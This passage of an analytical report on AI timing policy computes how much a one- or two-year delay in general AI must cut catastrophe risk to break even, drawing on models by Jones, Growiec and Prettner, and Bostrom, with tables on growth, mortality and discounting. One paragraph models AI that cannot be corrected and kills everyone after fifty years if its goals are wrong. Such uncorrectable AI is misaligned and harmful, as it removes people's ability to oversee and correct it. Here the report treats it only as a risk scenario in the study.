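| Eightfold gain over 30 years | 0.36 points | 0.18 points |
| Even odds of 30 percent or 3 percent, lasting | 1.0 points | 0.16 points |
| 30 percent chance of 30 percent, otherwise 3 percent | 0.78 points | 0.12 points |

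At a gamma of 2, fifteen years of explosive growth are worth almost as much as explosive growth that never ends, so the dispute over physical limits matters only if gamma is near 1. Doubts about whether growth will be explosive at all lower the break-even at either value.

In the averages, a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not growth explodes. Jones, however, thinks AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. If all of the risk lies in the explosive case, each point of risk removed protects a richer future. At even odds of explosive growth, the risk reduction needed to break even then falls from 1.0 to 0.68 points when gamma is 1, but hardly changes when gamma is 2.

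Two further adjustments lower the break-even slightly. First, explosive growth requires heavy investment. If people raised their saving from 20 to 40 percent of output to pay for it, their consumption would fall by a quarter at first, then return to nearly its earlier level after a year of 30 percent growth. Second, chips would get cheaper during a delay. If their price kept halving every two and a half years, the computing power for each digital worker would cost 24 percent less after a year's wait, so the economy could add workers faster once general AI arrived. This would recover part of the lost year, provided the delay did not also stop companies from developing and making better chips.

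## The break-even point across the whole range of forecasts

Forecasts of growth with general AI range from just above the usual 2 percent a year to more than 30 percent. The table compares them and adds infinite growth, the theoretical maximum. For each growth rate, it lists the break-even risk reduction for a one-year delay and the adopt-or-never cutoff. The figures are original calculations using Jones's model with the standard settings. Jones has published only a few of the cutoffs.

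| Effect of AI on growth | Break-even, gamma 1 | Break-even, gamma 2 | Cutoff, gamma 1 | Cutoff, gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain of 0.66 percent | 0.0017 points | 0.0016 points | 0.085 percent | 0.042 percent |
| 0.07 points a year, lasting | 0.0099 points | 0.0052 points | 0.50 percent | 0.13 percent |
| One point a year, lasting | 0.13 points | 0.059 points | 6.7 percent | 1.5 percent |
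| Two points a year, lasting | 0.25 points | 0.098 points | 12.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Growth of 10 percent | 0.72 points | 0.19 points | 36 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Growth of 30 percent | 1.3 points | 0.25 points | 67 percent | 6.3 percent |
| Infinite growth | 2.0 points | 0.28 points | 100 percent | 7.1 percent |

At gamma 1, infinite growth would make welfare infinite, so the last row gives the limits of the results as growth gets faster.

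### Why the break-even levels off

The break-even rises about 800-fold at gamma 1 and 150-fold at gamma 2 between Acemoglu's one-off gain and growth of 30 percent. Most of the rise comes before growth reaches 10 percent, by which point the break-even has risen about 430-fold at gamma 1 and 120-fold at gamma 2. Tripling growth from 10 to 30 percent multiplies it by only 1.8 at gamma 1 and 1.3 at gamma 2.

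At gamma 2, the reason is the ceiling on utility. AI can recover at most the 25 years of consumption that people lose by approaching the ceiling slowly. Growth of 3 percent recovers 5 of those years, growth of 10 percent recovers 16.7, or two thirds, and growth of 30 percent recovers 21.9.

When gamma is 1, the gain rises with growth without limit. It is worth 200 years of consumption at 10 percent growth and 700 at 30 percent. But faster growth also raises the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy, from 550 years of consumption to 1,050. Removing a percentage point of risk is therefore worth nearly twice as much, which offsets much of the larger loss from waiting.

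Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10 percent "would be just as good as a singularity", because everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates. For a delay calculation, this is roughly true at gamma 2, where moving from 10 percent growth to infinite growth raises the break-even only from 0.19 to 0.28 points. But the same change nearly triples the break-even at gamma 1, so the claim is far from true there.

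Because the break-even levels off, some of the disagreement between forecasters matters less than it seems to. The economists in Karger's survey expect general AI to add about one percentage point to growth, while explosive growth would add 28. Yet the break-even for explosive growth is only about four times as high at gamma 2, and ten times as high at gamma 1. Someone undecided between modest forecasts would find it more useful to know whether the gains would last, since that alone changes the break-even for Acemoglu's estimate by a factor of three to six. If the choice is between 10 and 30 percent growth, a better forecast would change the break-even little unless gamma is close to 1.

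### The most that a delay can cost

However fast AI makes the economy grow, a delay that only shifts the future by a given number of years can't cost more than a fixed share of that future. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let V be the total discounted welfare of a future in which general AI arrives today.
2. If AI arrives D years late, the same future starts D years later. Discounting at rate r reduces its value to exp(−rD) × V. People will be somewhat richer by then, so the true value is at least this high.
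3. During the wait, people go on living ordinary lives. As long as those lives are worth living, the years of waiting add something to welfare.
4. Welfare with the delay is therefore at least exp(−rD) × V, and the loss is at most V × (1 − exp(−rD)).

Removing one percentage point of risk is worth one percent of V, so the break-even can't exceed 1 − exp(−rD), expressed in percentage points. At the standard discount rate of 2 percent, the limit is 2.0 points for a one-year delay, 3.9 for two years, 9.5 for five years and 18 for ten.

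The proof doesn't depend on growth, gamma, or whether the benefits of AI come as income, better health or anything else. Anyone who believes a year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points can therefore support the delay without taking a position on how much growth AI would bring. This is useful mainly to people who already think the risk is high. If the risk is 1 percent to begin with, no delay can lower it by 2 points, and whether to delay again depends on growth and gamma.

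When gamma is less than 1, the maximum break-even is below the limit, even though extra income keeps even more of its value. At a gamma of 0.7, a one-year delay loses at most 1.4 percent of the future's value, because ordinary growth during the wait leaves people with a higher income for AI to multiply, and that higher starting point is worth more to them.

At gamma 2, the loss is always far below the limit because life is already good. Today's utility is one unit below the ceiling, so people lose at most one unit by waiting a year. That is just under 0.29 percent of the 350 units that the whole future is worth at the ceiling, and the exact calculation in the table gives 0.28 percent.

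The limit is nearly proportional to the discount rate. For a one-year delay, it is 1.0 points at a rate of 1 percent and 3.9 points at 4 percent. A lower discount rate can therefore have opposite effects on the case for a short delay and the case for giving up AI forever. With 30 percent growth and gamma 1, lowering the rate from 2 to 1 percent reduces the break-even for a one-year delay from 1.3 to 0.77 points, but raises the adopt-or-never cutoff from 67 to 78 percent because the distant wealth from AI counts for more.

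When utility has a ceiling, a lower discount rate also lowers the cutoff. Jones finds that, if AI leads to infinite growth, reducing the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at gamma 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at gamma 3. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because a catastrophe would destroy an endless future that counts almost in full, while AI would only bring forward a standard of living that ordinary growth would approach anyway.

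The limit of 2.0 points is based on the assumption that after a one-year delay everything arrives a full year late. Gan points out that a company could catch up after a pause, because the computing power available to it would keep growing while it waited. It would then pass the later milestones faster than it could have without the pause and finish the last stage of development less than a year late. If it finished eight months late, the limit would be 1.3 points. However, Gan assumes in the model that the risk of each step forward rises in proportion to speed. If the risk rises more steeply than that, catching up could undo some of the safety gained from the pause.

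Like the break-even formula, the limit applies only to a delay that ends and leaves AI's benefits intact. An advocate of a short delay has to argue separately that the delay would do both.

### Jones's results for fast growth and singularities

In Jones's simplest model, each year of using AI makes everyone 10 percent richer in all later years but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten years of consumption, where ten is the 10 percent growth rate divided by the 1 percent yearly risk. Today they value it at about six, but they value it more as they get richer, and they should stop using AI when the value reaches ten.

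How long it takes for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption depends on gamma. At gamma 1, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption has to increase 55-fold first, which is a little more than the present gap in living standards between the United States and the poorest countries. People in the model therefore use AI for forty years and accept a one-in-three risk of extinction. At gamma 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and this reaches ten when people are only 57 percent richer. At gamma 3, they stop after 2.4 years with a total risk of 2 percent, about half the figures at gamma 2.

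If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, ten divided by two is five, which is below six, so people should not use AI at all. This holds at every value of gamma Jones considers, including gamma 1, where doubling the risk cuts the best period of use from forty years to none. The break-even risk is about 1.7 percent a year. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and says the real uncertainty surely covers both. Even if the model is right, a rule this sensitive to a number nobody can measure is a poor guide to policy.

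His second model, which the break-even formula extends, replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. For a singularity, he assumes that consumption becomes infinite on the day of adoption. Without any effect on life expectancy, he gets these cutoffs:

| Gamma | Growth of 10 percent | Immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 percent | 93.4 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent |

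At a gamma of exactly 1 or less, the cutoff for a singularity is 100 percent. The jump down to 7.1 percent at gamma 2 may look suspicious, but it follows from two simple facts about the model. When gamma is above 1, the singularity cutoff is

1 / (1 + 6 × (gamma − 1)) × r / (r + (gamma − 1) × growth without AI)

The first fraction is the gap between today's utility and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. At gamma 2 it is one seventh, since people have 6 units out of a possible 7. Ordinary growth would narrow that gap even without AI, and the second fraction is the share left for a singularity to close. At gamma 2 it is one half, so a singularity is worth half of one seventh, or 7.1 percent, of the maximum possible utility. At gamma 3 the fractions are one thirteenth and one third, so a singularity is worth 2.6 percent.

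In a 2025 presentation, Jones summarised his risk cutoffs as 33 percent with log utility and "2% or less" when gamma is 2 or 3. The "2% or less" figure fits only gamma 3. Both of his models give between 4 and 5 percent at gamma 2, so 2 to 5 percent is a fairer summary. The cutoffs rise steeply if AI also lowers mortality, because the benefit of lower mortality isn't capped the way the benefit of higher income is.

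### How much depends on gamma

The comparison of gamma 1 with gamma 2 hides how much of the change happens just above 1. The following break-evens for a one-year delay, again original calculations on the standard settings, include the values in between and beyond:

| Growth with general AI | Gamma 1 | Gamma 1.5 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 0.13 points | 0.082 points | 0.059 points | 0.038 points |
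| 10 percent | 0.72 points | 0.30 points | 0.19 points | 0.11 points |
| 30 percent | 1.3 points | 0.42 points | 0.25 points | 0.14 points |
| Infinite | 2.0 points | 0.49 points | 0.28 points | 0.15 points |

If growth with AI is 30 percent, raising gamma from 1 to 1.5 lowers the break-even point by more than cutting the growth rate to 10 percent would. Two people who agree about the economic effects of AI can therefore arrive at break-even points that differ by a factor of three because they assign different values to the income of people who are already rich. Gamma matters less with 3 percent growth because people stay close to today's income for longer.

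The direct evidence on gamma comes from how individuals behave. Growiec and Prettner base their range of values on studies from 1988 to 2006 and use 1.5 as their baseline, which is a sensible central value. But none of these studies could include people fifty times as rich as today's Americans. A curve fitted to choices between ordinary incomes may have the wrong shape at incomes nobody has had, and when growth is explosive, most of the welfare in the calculation comes from such incomes. Growiec and Prettner mention a more general kind of utility function, with separate parameters for how people spread their spending over time and how they feel about risk, but leave it for later research.

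Gamma also determines how much rich and poor people should disagree. In Jones's model, if gamma is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, while someone with twice the average values it at 13 years. If AI raises growth to 10 percent for both, the break-even for a one-year delay is 0.39 points for the poorer person and 0.094 for the richer one. If gamma is 1, the two break-evens are close, at 0.77 and 0.68 points. The standard settings describe an average American, and most of the world is much poorer. If gamma is well above 1, people in poor countries would lose more from a delay than the main table suggests, provided the growth from AI reached them.

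By this logic, the wealthy founders of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. They don't seem to be, and Jones wonders in his presentation whether entrepreneurs are simply not very averse to risk. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and chief executives will decide, under pressure from their competitors, whether to deploy the most powerful AI. They think these people's careers and public statements suggest an unusually high tolerance for existential risk, which in their view a gamma of 1 or less partly captures. That is reasonable for predicting what will happen, but a delay calculation is meant to find what would be best for everyone affected, so the preferences of a few decision-makers are no reason to use a lower gamma in it.

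### Why Growiec and Prettner accept far less risk

Growiec and Prettner use nearly the same method as Jones but get much smaller acceptable risks. In their baseline, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, people discount the future at 3 percent, and gamma is 1.5. They conclude that society should develop such AI only if the one-time risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. (One sentence in their paper mistakenly gives 0.0028 percent, but their table and summary both show 0.28 percent.) Jones's cutoff for 10 percent growth is 4.9 percent, even with gamma at 2, which should make people more cautious.

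The gap comes from how Growiec and Prettner measure the value of being alive. Their assumptions about growth and discounting can't explain it. They assume faster growth with AI than Jones does and slightly slower growth without it, and both choices raise the acceptable risk. Their higher discount rate also raises it when gamma is above 1.

Any such model needs a level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Jones sets it indirectly, by choosing the constant in the utility function so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, which matches what people pay to avoid small risks. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and measure consumption, C, in multiples of that minimum. When gamma is 2, utility is 1 − 1/C, so it reaches half of its maximum at C = 2 and 99 percent at C = 100.

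The result therefore depends on how far above subsistence people are today. Working backwards from the risks in Growiec and Prettner's results implies that people start at about 47,000 times subsistence. For a person who consumes $40,000 a year, this would put subsistence at less than a dollar a year. Someone that far above subsistence is already almost at the ceiling, so AI can add almost nothing, and even a tiny risk of death outweighs the gain.

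The table shows what this implies for the value of a year of life. The last column keeps the same growth and discount rates but values a year of life at six years of consumption, as Jones does. The two right-hand columns are this report's own calculations.

| Gamma | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
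|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 percent | 11 years of consumption | 59 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent | 430 years of consumption | 16 percent |
| 2 | 0.001 percent | 47,000 years of consumption | 7.8 percent |

The two approaches give nearly the same result at gamma 1, but their results differ by a factor of more than fifty at gamma 1.5 and several thousand at gamma 2. The whole difference comes from the value of life, the only thing that changes between the second column and the last.

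The implied values are hard to reconcile with how people behave. If a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption, it would be worth about $17 million, and forty remaining years would be worth nearly $690 million. Avoiding a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would be worth about $69,000, whereas surveys and wages suggest about $1,000. A more realistic subsistence level removes most of this gap. If subsistence were $500 a year and consumption $40,000, the acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's baseline would be 6.9 percent instead of 0.28 percent.

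A special aversion to extinction would be a better reason to accept less risk than Jones does, but Growiec and Prettner's high value of life doesn't come from such an aversion. They suggest that a higher discount rate could represent it, but their own results show why this doesn't work. In the baseline, raising the rate from 3 to 5 percent leaves the acceptable risk at 0.28 percent.

Two of their other findings follow from the same 0.28 percent limit. If extinction is certain to happen some time after AI takes over, they find that society should accept AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. With 3 percent discounting, the years beyond that date make up 0.28 percent of all future welfare. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, 63 years is enough. They also consider AI that starts out safe but can't be corrected, and that kills everyone after fifty years if its goals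 turn out to be wrong. The highest acceptable probability of wrong goals is then 1.2 percent, which is higher only because the loss comes later and is discounted more.

In a further case, the risk builds up as the economy grows, for example through side effects that the AI fails to notice. The yearly danger then rises with the logarithm of consumption, and extinction is certain sooner or later. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, AI is never worth accepting under these conditions. Their high value of life contributes to this result too, but so does the assumption that faster growth makes the world more dangerous and nobody responds.

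They calculate the value of safety at gamma 1, so those estimates depend less on this problem. At gamma 1, society would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Valuing a year of life at six years of consumption lowers this only to about 80 percent. Yet with the same preferences, society would accept a 45 percent risk if the only alternative were never to have AI. These results are consistent because an enormously valuable future with AI justifies both taking a large risk to reach it and giving up a great deal to reduce that risk. A high adopt-or-never cutoff is therefore no argument against a short delay, which keeps most of that future and may improve the odds of reaching it.

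In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, a one-year delay breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.011 percentage points, or 1 in 9,000. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, the delay must reduce risk by 0.60 percentage points to break even. Their valuation of life therefore lowers the break-even for explosive growth to about what the standard settings give for a lasting gain of 0.07 percentage points a year.

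## When the benefit is longer lives

All the break-evens so far count the benefits of AI as income. General AI might also cure cancer or slow ageing, and a growth forecast leaves out most of the value of doing so. At gamma 2, extra income soon adds little utility as people get richer, but an extra year of life is still worth 6 units of utility at today's income and almost 7 to someone who is very rich.

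Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change a person's chance of being alive next year. Someone with a 1 percent yearly chance of dying from illness and a 1 percent yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would be just as safe if those chances were 0.5 and 1.5 percent. AI that prevents many ordinary deaths can therefore offset much of the danger it creates.

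### What halving mortality does to the results

Jones supposes that AI, if it goes well, cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which in his model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Mortality is part of the effective discount rate, so that rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. At gamma 2 and 10 percent growth, welfare with AI becomes

7 / 0.015 − 1 / (0.015 + 0.10) = 458 years of consumption

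instead of 341.7, and the adopt-or-never cutoff rises from 4.9 to 1 − 325 / 458, or 29.0 percent. His other cutoffs also rise:

| Gamma | 10 percent growth, same mortality | 10 percent growth, mortality halved | Infinite growth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 percent | 57.2 percent | 95.1 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29.0 percent | 30.4 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 26.9 percent |

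If AI halves mortality, raising the growth forecast from 10 percent to infinity adds less than two percentage points to the cutoff when gamma is 2 or 3.

The delay calculation works as before. For one year at gamma 2 and 10 percent growth, the steps are:

1. During the wait, people live as they do now, which is worth 5.95 years of consumption.
2. The future with AI starts a year later, when people are 2 percent richer. Seen from today, it is worth 449.1 years.
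3. The total is 455.0 years, compared with 458.0 without the delay. The loss of 2.95 years is 0.64 percent of 458.0, so the break-even risk reduction is 0.64 percentage points.

The next table repeats this for other growth rates and adds a smaller health benefit, a fall in mortality of one tenth.

| Growth with general AI, lasting | Same mortality | Mortality down by a tenth | Mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
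| 2.07 percent | 0.0052 points | 0.10 points | 0.50 points |
| 3 percent | 0.059 points | 0.16 points | 0.54 points |
| 10 percent | 0.19 points | 0.28 points | 0.64 points |
| 30 percent | 0.25 points | 0.33 points | 0.68 points |

If AI affects only income, the break-even at 10 percent growth is about 37 times the break-even at 2.07 percent. If AI also halves mortality, it is only 1.3 times as high, so the growth forecast matters little. With halved mortality, the forecast matters more at gamma 1, where the break-even is 0.51 points at 2.07 percent growth, 1.1 at 10 percent and 1.6 at 30 percent.

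During a year of waiting, 1 percent of people die instead of 0.5 percent. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay has to lower the probability of extinction by about half a percentage point to save as many people as it loses. Lost income adds about 0.15 points to the required reduction at 10 percent growth and almost nothing at 2.07 percent.

This probably overstates the loss. In Jones's model everyone has the same chance of dying, so each person saved can expect to live as long as anyone else. In reality, most people who die are old. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so halving them at every age would add only about eight years to a typical life. To double life expectancy, AI would have to slow ageing itself. If each person saved lived another 15 years, while the average person alive had 45 years left, the half point would shrink to about 0.17 points, which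 is still more than thirty times the break-even for 2.07 percent growth alone.

### Could mortality halve while growth stays modest?

Jones pairs halved mortality with growth of 10 percent or more, reasoning that AI able to speed up the economy that much would surely improve medicine too. Pairing halved mortality with 2.07 percent growth needs a separate argument.

Life expectancy can in principle rise a lot without explosive economic growth, because GDP is a poor measure of health. US life expectancy rose by about thirty years during the twentieth century, while income per person grew by only about 2 percent a year. A cheap drug that prevented most heart disease would add little to GDP.

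But people who forecast modest growth have reasons that also apply to medicine. Someone who accepts Acemoglu's forecast because they expect no large scientific breakthroughs within ten years can't also assume that AI will soon halve mortality. Bostrom thinks AI just short of general intelligence is unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

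The combination is more plausible in the rapid scenario of Karger's survey, in which AI greatly speeds up research but the median economist expects only 3.5 percent growth. Slow adoption and energy shortages might hold back medicine less than the rest of the economy.

The result would not change much if the medical benefits came later. If growth rose to 2.07 percent when general AI arrived, but mortality halved only ten years after that, a one-year delay would break even at 0.43 points instead of 0.50. The delay would still postpone the fall in mortality by a year, and discounting removes only part of that benefit's value.

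Even a small chance of longer lives can outweigh a modest gain in income. With a 10 percent chance that mortality halves, and growth of 2.07 percent either way, the break-even is 0.07 percentage points, about thirteen times what it is for income alone. For someone with a modest growth forecast, general AI's effect on medicine therefore deserves more attention than the second decimal place of the growth rate.

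If specialised drug-design tools could halve mortality without general AI, a delay would not reduce that benefit, provided companies could keep improving the tools in the meantime.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves income out. His "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" concerns AI far more capable than people, though he draws no sharp line between this and general AI. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes.

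He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count people who might be born later. On his view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of existing people, and the generations that would never be born don't add to the loss.

His first model has only two options, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

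(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends on how long the new lives are. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting costs 2.5 percent of the population, because a remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 1 in 40. The best moment to launch comes when another year of research would save fewer people than die during that year. In his model, that is when

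risk at launch = (m − n) / (m + s)

where m is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), n is the death rate after it (0.0007), and s is the rate at which research lowers the risk. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, s is 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 19 percent. If it removes half the risk each year, they should wait until 3.4 percent. The formula gives these waiting times:

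| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1 percent of it a year | 10 percent a year | 50 percent a year | 90 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20 percent | Launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 percent | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

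In the model, long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research makes moderate or slow progress. When research is fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch. When research is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, so launching is better than waiting unless the risk is extreme.

Under Bostrom's assumptions, when the initial risk is small, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 2.4 percentage points. This is above the 2.0-point limit derived earlier for a one-year delay, which assumes an effective discount rate of 2 percent. Bostrom's basic model has no impatience and no births, so a death rate of 2.5 percent replaces the discount rate and raises the limit to 2.5 points.

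### What the later models add

The basic model treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to one today, and life after the launch as no better than life before it. Under these assumptions, if research removes 10 percent of the risk a year, people should stop waiting when the risk falls to 19 percent. Discounting the future at 3 percent lowers this threshold to 15 percent, since people then care less about the centuries they could gain. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as now, the same discounting raises the threshold from 19 to 25 percent, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If life becomes ten times as good, the threshold is 32 percent, and even infinitely good lives can't raise it above 34 percent. People who expect such a future mainly want to reach it, and they might miss it by waiting too long or by launching too early.

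Bostrom also accounts for people's caution about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He represents this caution with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people value length of life. This curvature is separate from gamma, which describes income, and is much lower. Including this caution makes the best waits longer, but not dramatically.

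A further model divides the wait into two phases, before and after general AI exists. In the first phase, researchers have to work on weaker systems. In the second, they can test the real one and use it to help with the research before anyone deploys it widely. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at the start of the second phase. In his scenarios, research at first removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year, then 25 percent, and eventually only 2 percent. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years and comes at the end, and in many scenarios it is even better to speed up the first phase in order to reach the second sooner.

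The advice depends on how much easier safety research becomes once the system exists. Bostrom's reasons for expecting a burst of progress at that point are plausible, but the rates are assumptions. If research went equally fast before and after the system was built, there would be no special reason to hurry through the first phase. His model also places the whole risk of catastrophe at launch, though a dangerous system might do harm before its developers decide to deploy it.

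Two more additions make the length of the pause depend on events. If AI just short of general intelligence spreads biological weapons or helps start a war, waiting becomes more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. An effective treatment for ageing would justify a longer pause. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they could wait fifty years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years.

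The other addition is safety testing. Developers start without knowing whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between. They run a test each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, and a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Such tests can't reliably separate a risk of 10 percent from one of 20, but repeated failures identify the worst systems. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance. This model is the closest of them all to a sensible policy, though it works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

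Bostrom also argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, healthy and comfortable people, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours an earlier launch. Bostrom rejects the idea that years beyond about seventy add little to a life, which would weaken this conclusion. Part of his evidence is a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

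He does not recommend a particular policy. A badly designed pause could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump afterwards, or turn into a permanent ban. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

### Objections to counting only existing people

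In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it as the result of an assumption. He is especially alarmed that some cases favour launching at once despite a 95 percent risk of killing everyone, and that policymakers might take the results literally. In the basic model, the 95 percent case arises when safety research makes no progress, so waiting achieves nothing. The calculation is therefore less reckless than it sounds, but people would still have to accept a 95 percent chance of death for a chance at a very long life.

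Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a thousand years of life. He expects they would find the question absurd. This is his guess, not a survey result, but Bostrom's model has the same weakness, since it is based on years of life and their quality rather than on evidence of what people want. Many people want their children to outlive them, or want humanity to continue, and would give up some of their own prospects for that.

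One critic proposed testing the case where people would sacrifice a tenth of their own life expectancy for all later generations. If the risk from launching AI starts at 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people would launch after about eight months, at a risk of 19 percent. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy could wait almost eleven years, by which time the risk would be 6.4 percent. A small concern for the future can therefore make the wait much longer, because life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it.

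Other critics think the model has too few outcomes. In the model, either everyone dies or everyone lives for centuries, but a small group might keep the new medicine for itself, or AI might leave people in a condition worse than death. Bostrom raises a related problem when he writes in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. Killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42 years, slightly more than 40. Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters, even to someone who cares only about existing people.

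In reply, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. He had planned a second analysis that would include future generations, but left it for later work that "might never get done". He regards the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics, worth studying separately, and does not claim that it is correct. He adds that governments in practice give even less weight to the distant future, or to foreigners, than his model does. He thinks the effects of concern for family roughly cancel, because older people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He agrees with critics that progress in longevity medicine or in preserving the dead would justify waiting longer, though he considers the obstacles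 to both large.

These replies reasonably defend studying one view at a time, but they are a weaker answer to Häggström's point about consent. He argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and the paper does not discuss this. Bostrom has responded that the decision will probably not come from an ideally legitimate process, so it is more useful to ask which way people should try to push it. That may be a fair prediction, but a patient normally has to agree to risky surgery, even if the surgeon is right about life expectancy.

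### When future generations count

Bostrom had himself made the best-known argument for the opposite priority. In 2003 he estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. With about ten trillion stars and ten billion people around each, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, even a century's delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, and Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

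On that reasoning, the reduction in risk needed for a one-year delay to break even is less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The argument depends on future lives being worth living and counting as much as present ones, and on the reduction in risk lasting. The figure also depends on people eventually being able to settle other stars, but the conclusion holds even if humanity stays on Earth and lasts only a million years, since the reduction needed would then be about 0.0001 percentage points.

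The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. In 2003, Bostrom noted that someone who counts only existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people need advanced technology before they die of old age. The later paper works out that case in detail.

Jones finds that the effect of giving future people more weight depends on whether AI lowers mortality. If AI brings infinite growth but does not lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the cutoff at gamma 2, as shown earlier. If AI also halves mortality, the same reduction in the discount rate, from 2 to 0.55 percent (measured before AI changes mortality), raises the cutoff from 30.4 to 91.2 percent at gamma 2 and from 26.9 to 91.0 percent at gamma 3.

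The reason is that the birth rate stays the same in his model. When fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. With little discounting, that ever-larger population dominates the calculation. Jones replies that the result doesn't depend on permanent population growth, and gives an example without it. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. This supports his claim that longer lives can justify large risks, but 50 percent is much less than 91 percent, so the assumption about births matters.

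It matters even more for a delay. The table compares one-year delays under four sets of assumptions. Jones's cases use a gamma of 2 and infinite growth.

| Who counts | Effect of AI on lives | Break-even for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people only, no discounting (Bostrom, 2026) | 1,400 years instead of 40 | 2.4 points |
| Present and future people, 2 percent discount rate (Jones) | Mortality halved | 0.71 points |
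| Present and future people, 0.55 percent discount rate (Jones) | Mortality halved | 0.51 points |
| All future people, no discounting (Bostrom, 2003) | Settlement of other stars | Under 0.0000001 points |

In Jones's model, lowering the discount rate triples the cutoff but reduces the break-even for a short delay. A lower discount rate also raises the cutoff and reduces the break-even when the benefit is income and gamma is 1.

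The break-even stops falling at half a percentage point because the model assumes that every person who dies during the wait would have had descendants. A population that loses an extra 0.5 percent this year is therefore 0.5 percent smaller in every later year. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, the number of people eventually depends on how much room there is, so later generations make up for the deaths and a delay loses only time. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries as people have lived longer, so it is doubtful that each life saved would enlarge the population forever. Without that assumption, almost any real reduction in risk justifies a year's wait if future people get nearly full weight.

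Someone who counts only existing people, and expects AI to give them very long lives, needs much stronger evidence that a delay would help. If the initial risk of catastrophe is below 2.4 percent, a one-year delay does more harm than good on that view, however much safety research reduces the risk.

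## Testing a slowdown of one or two years

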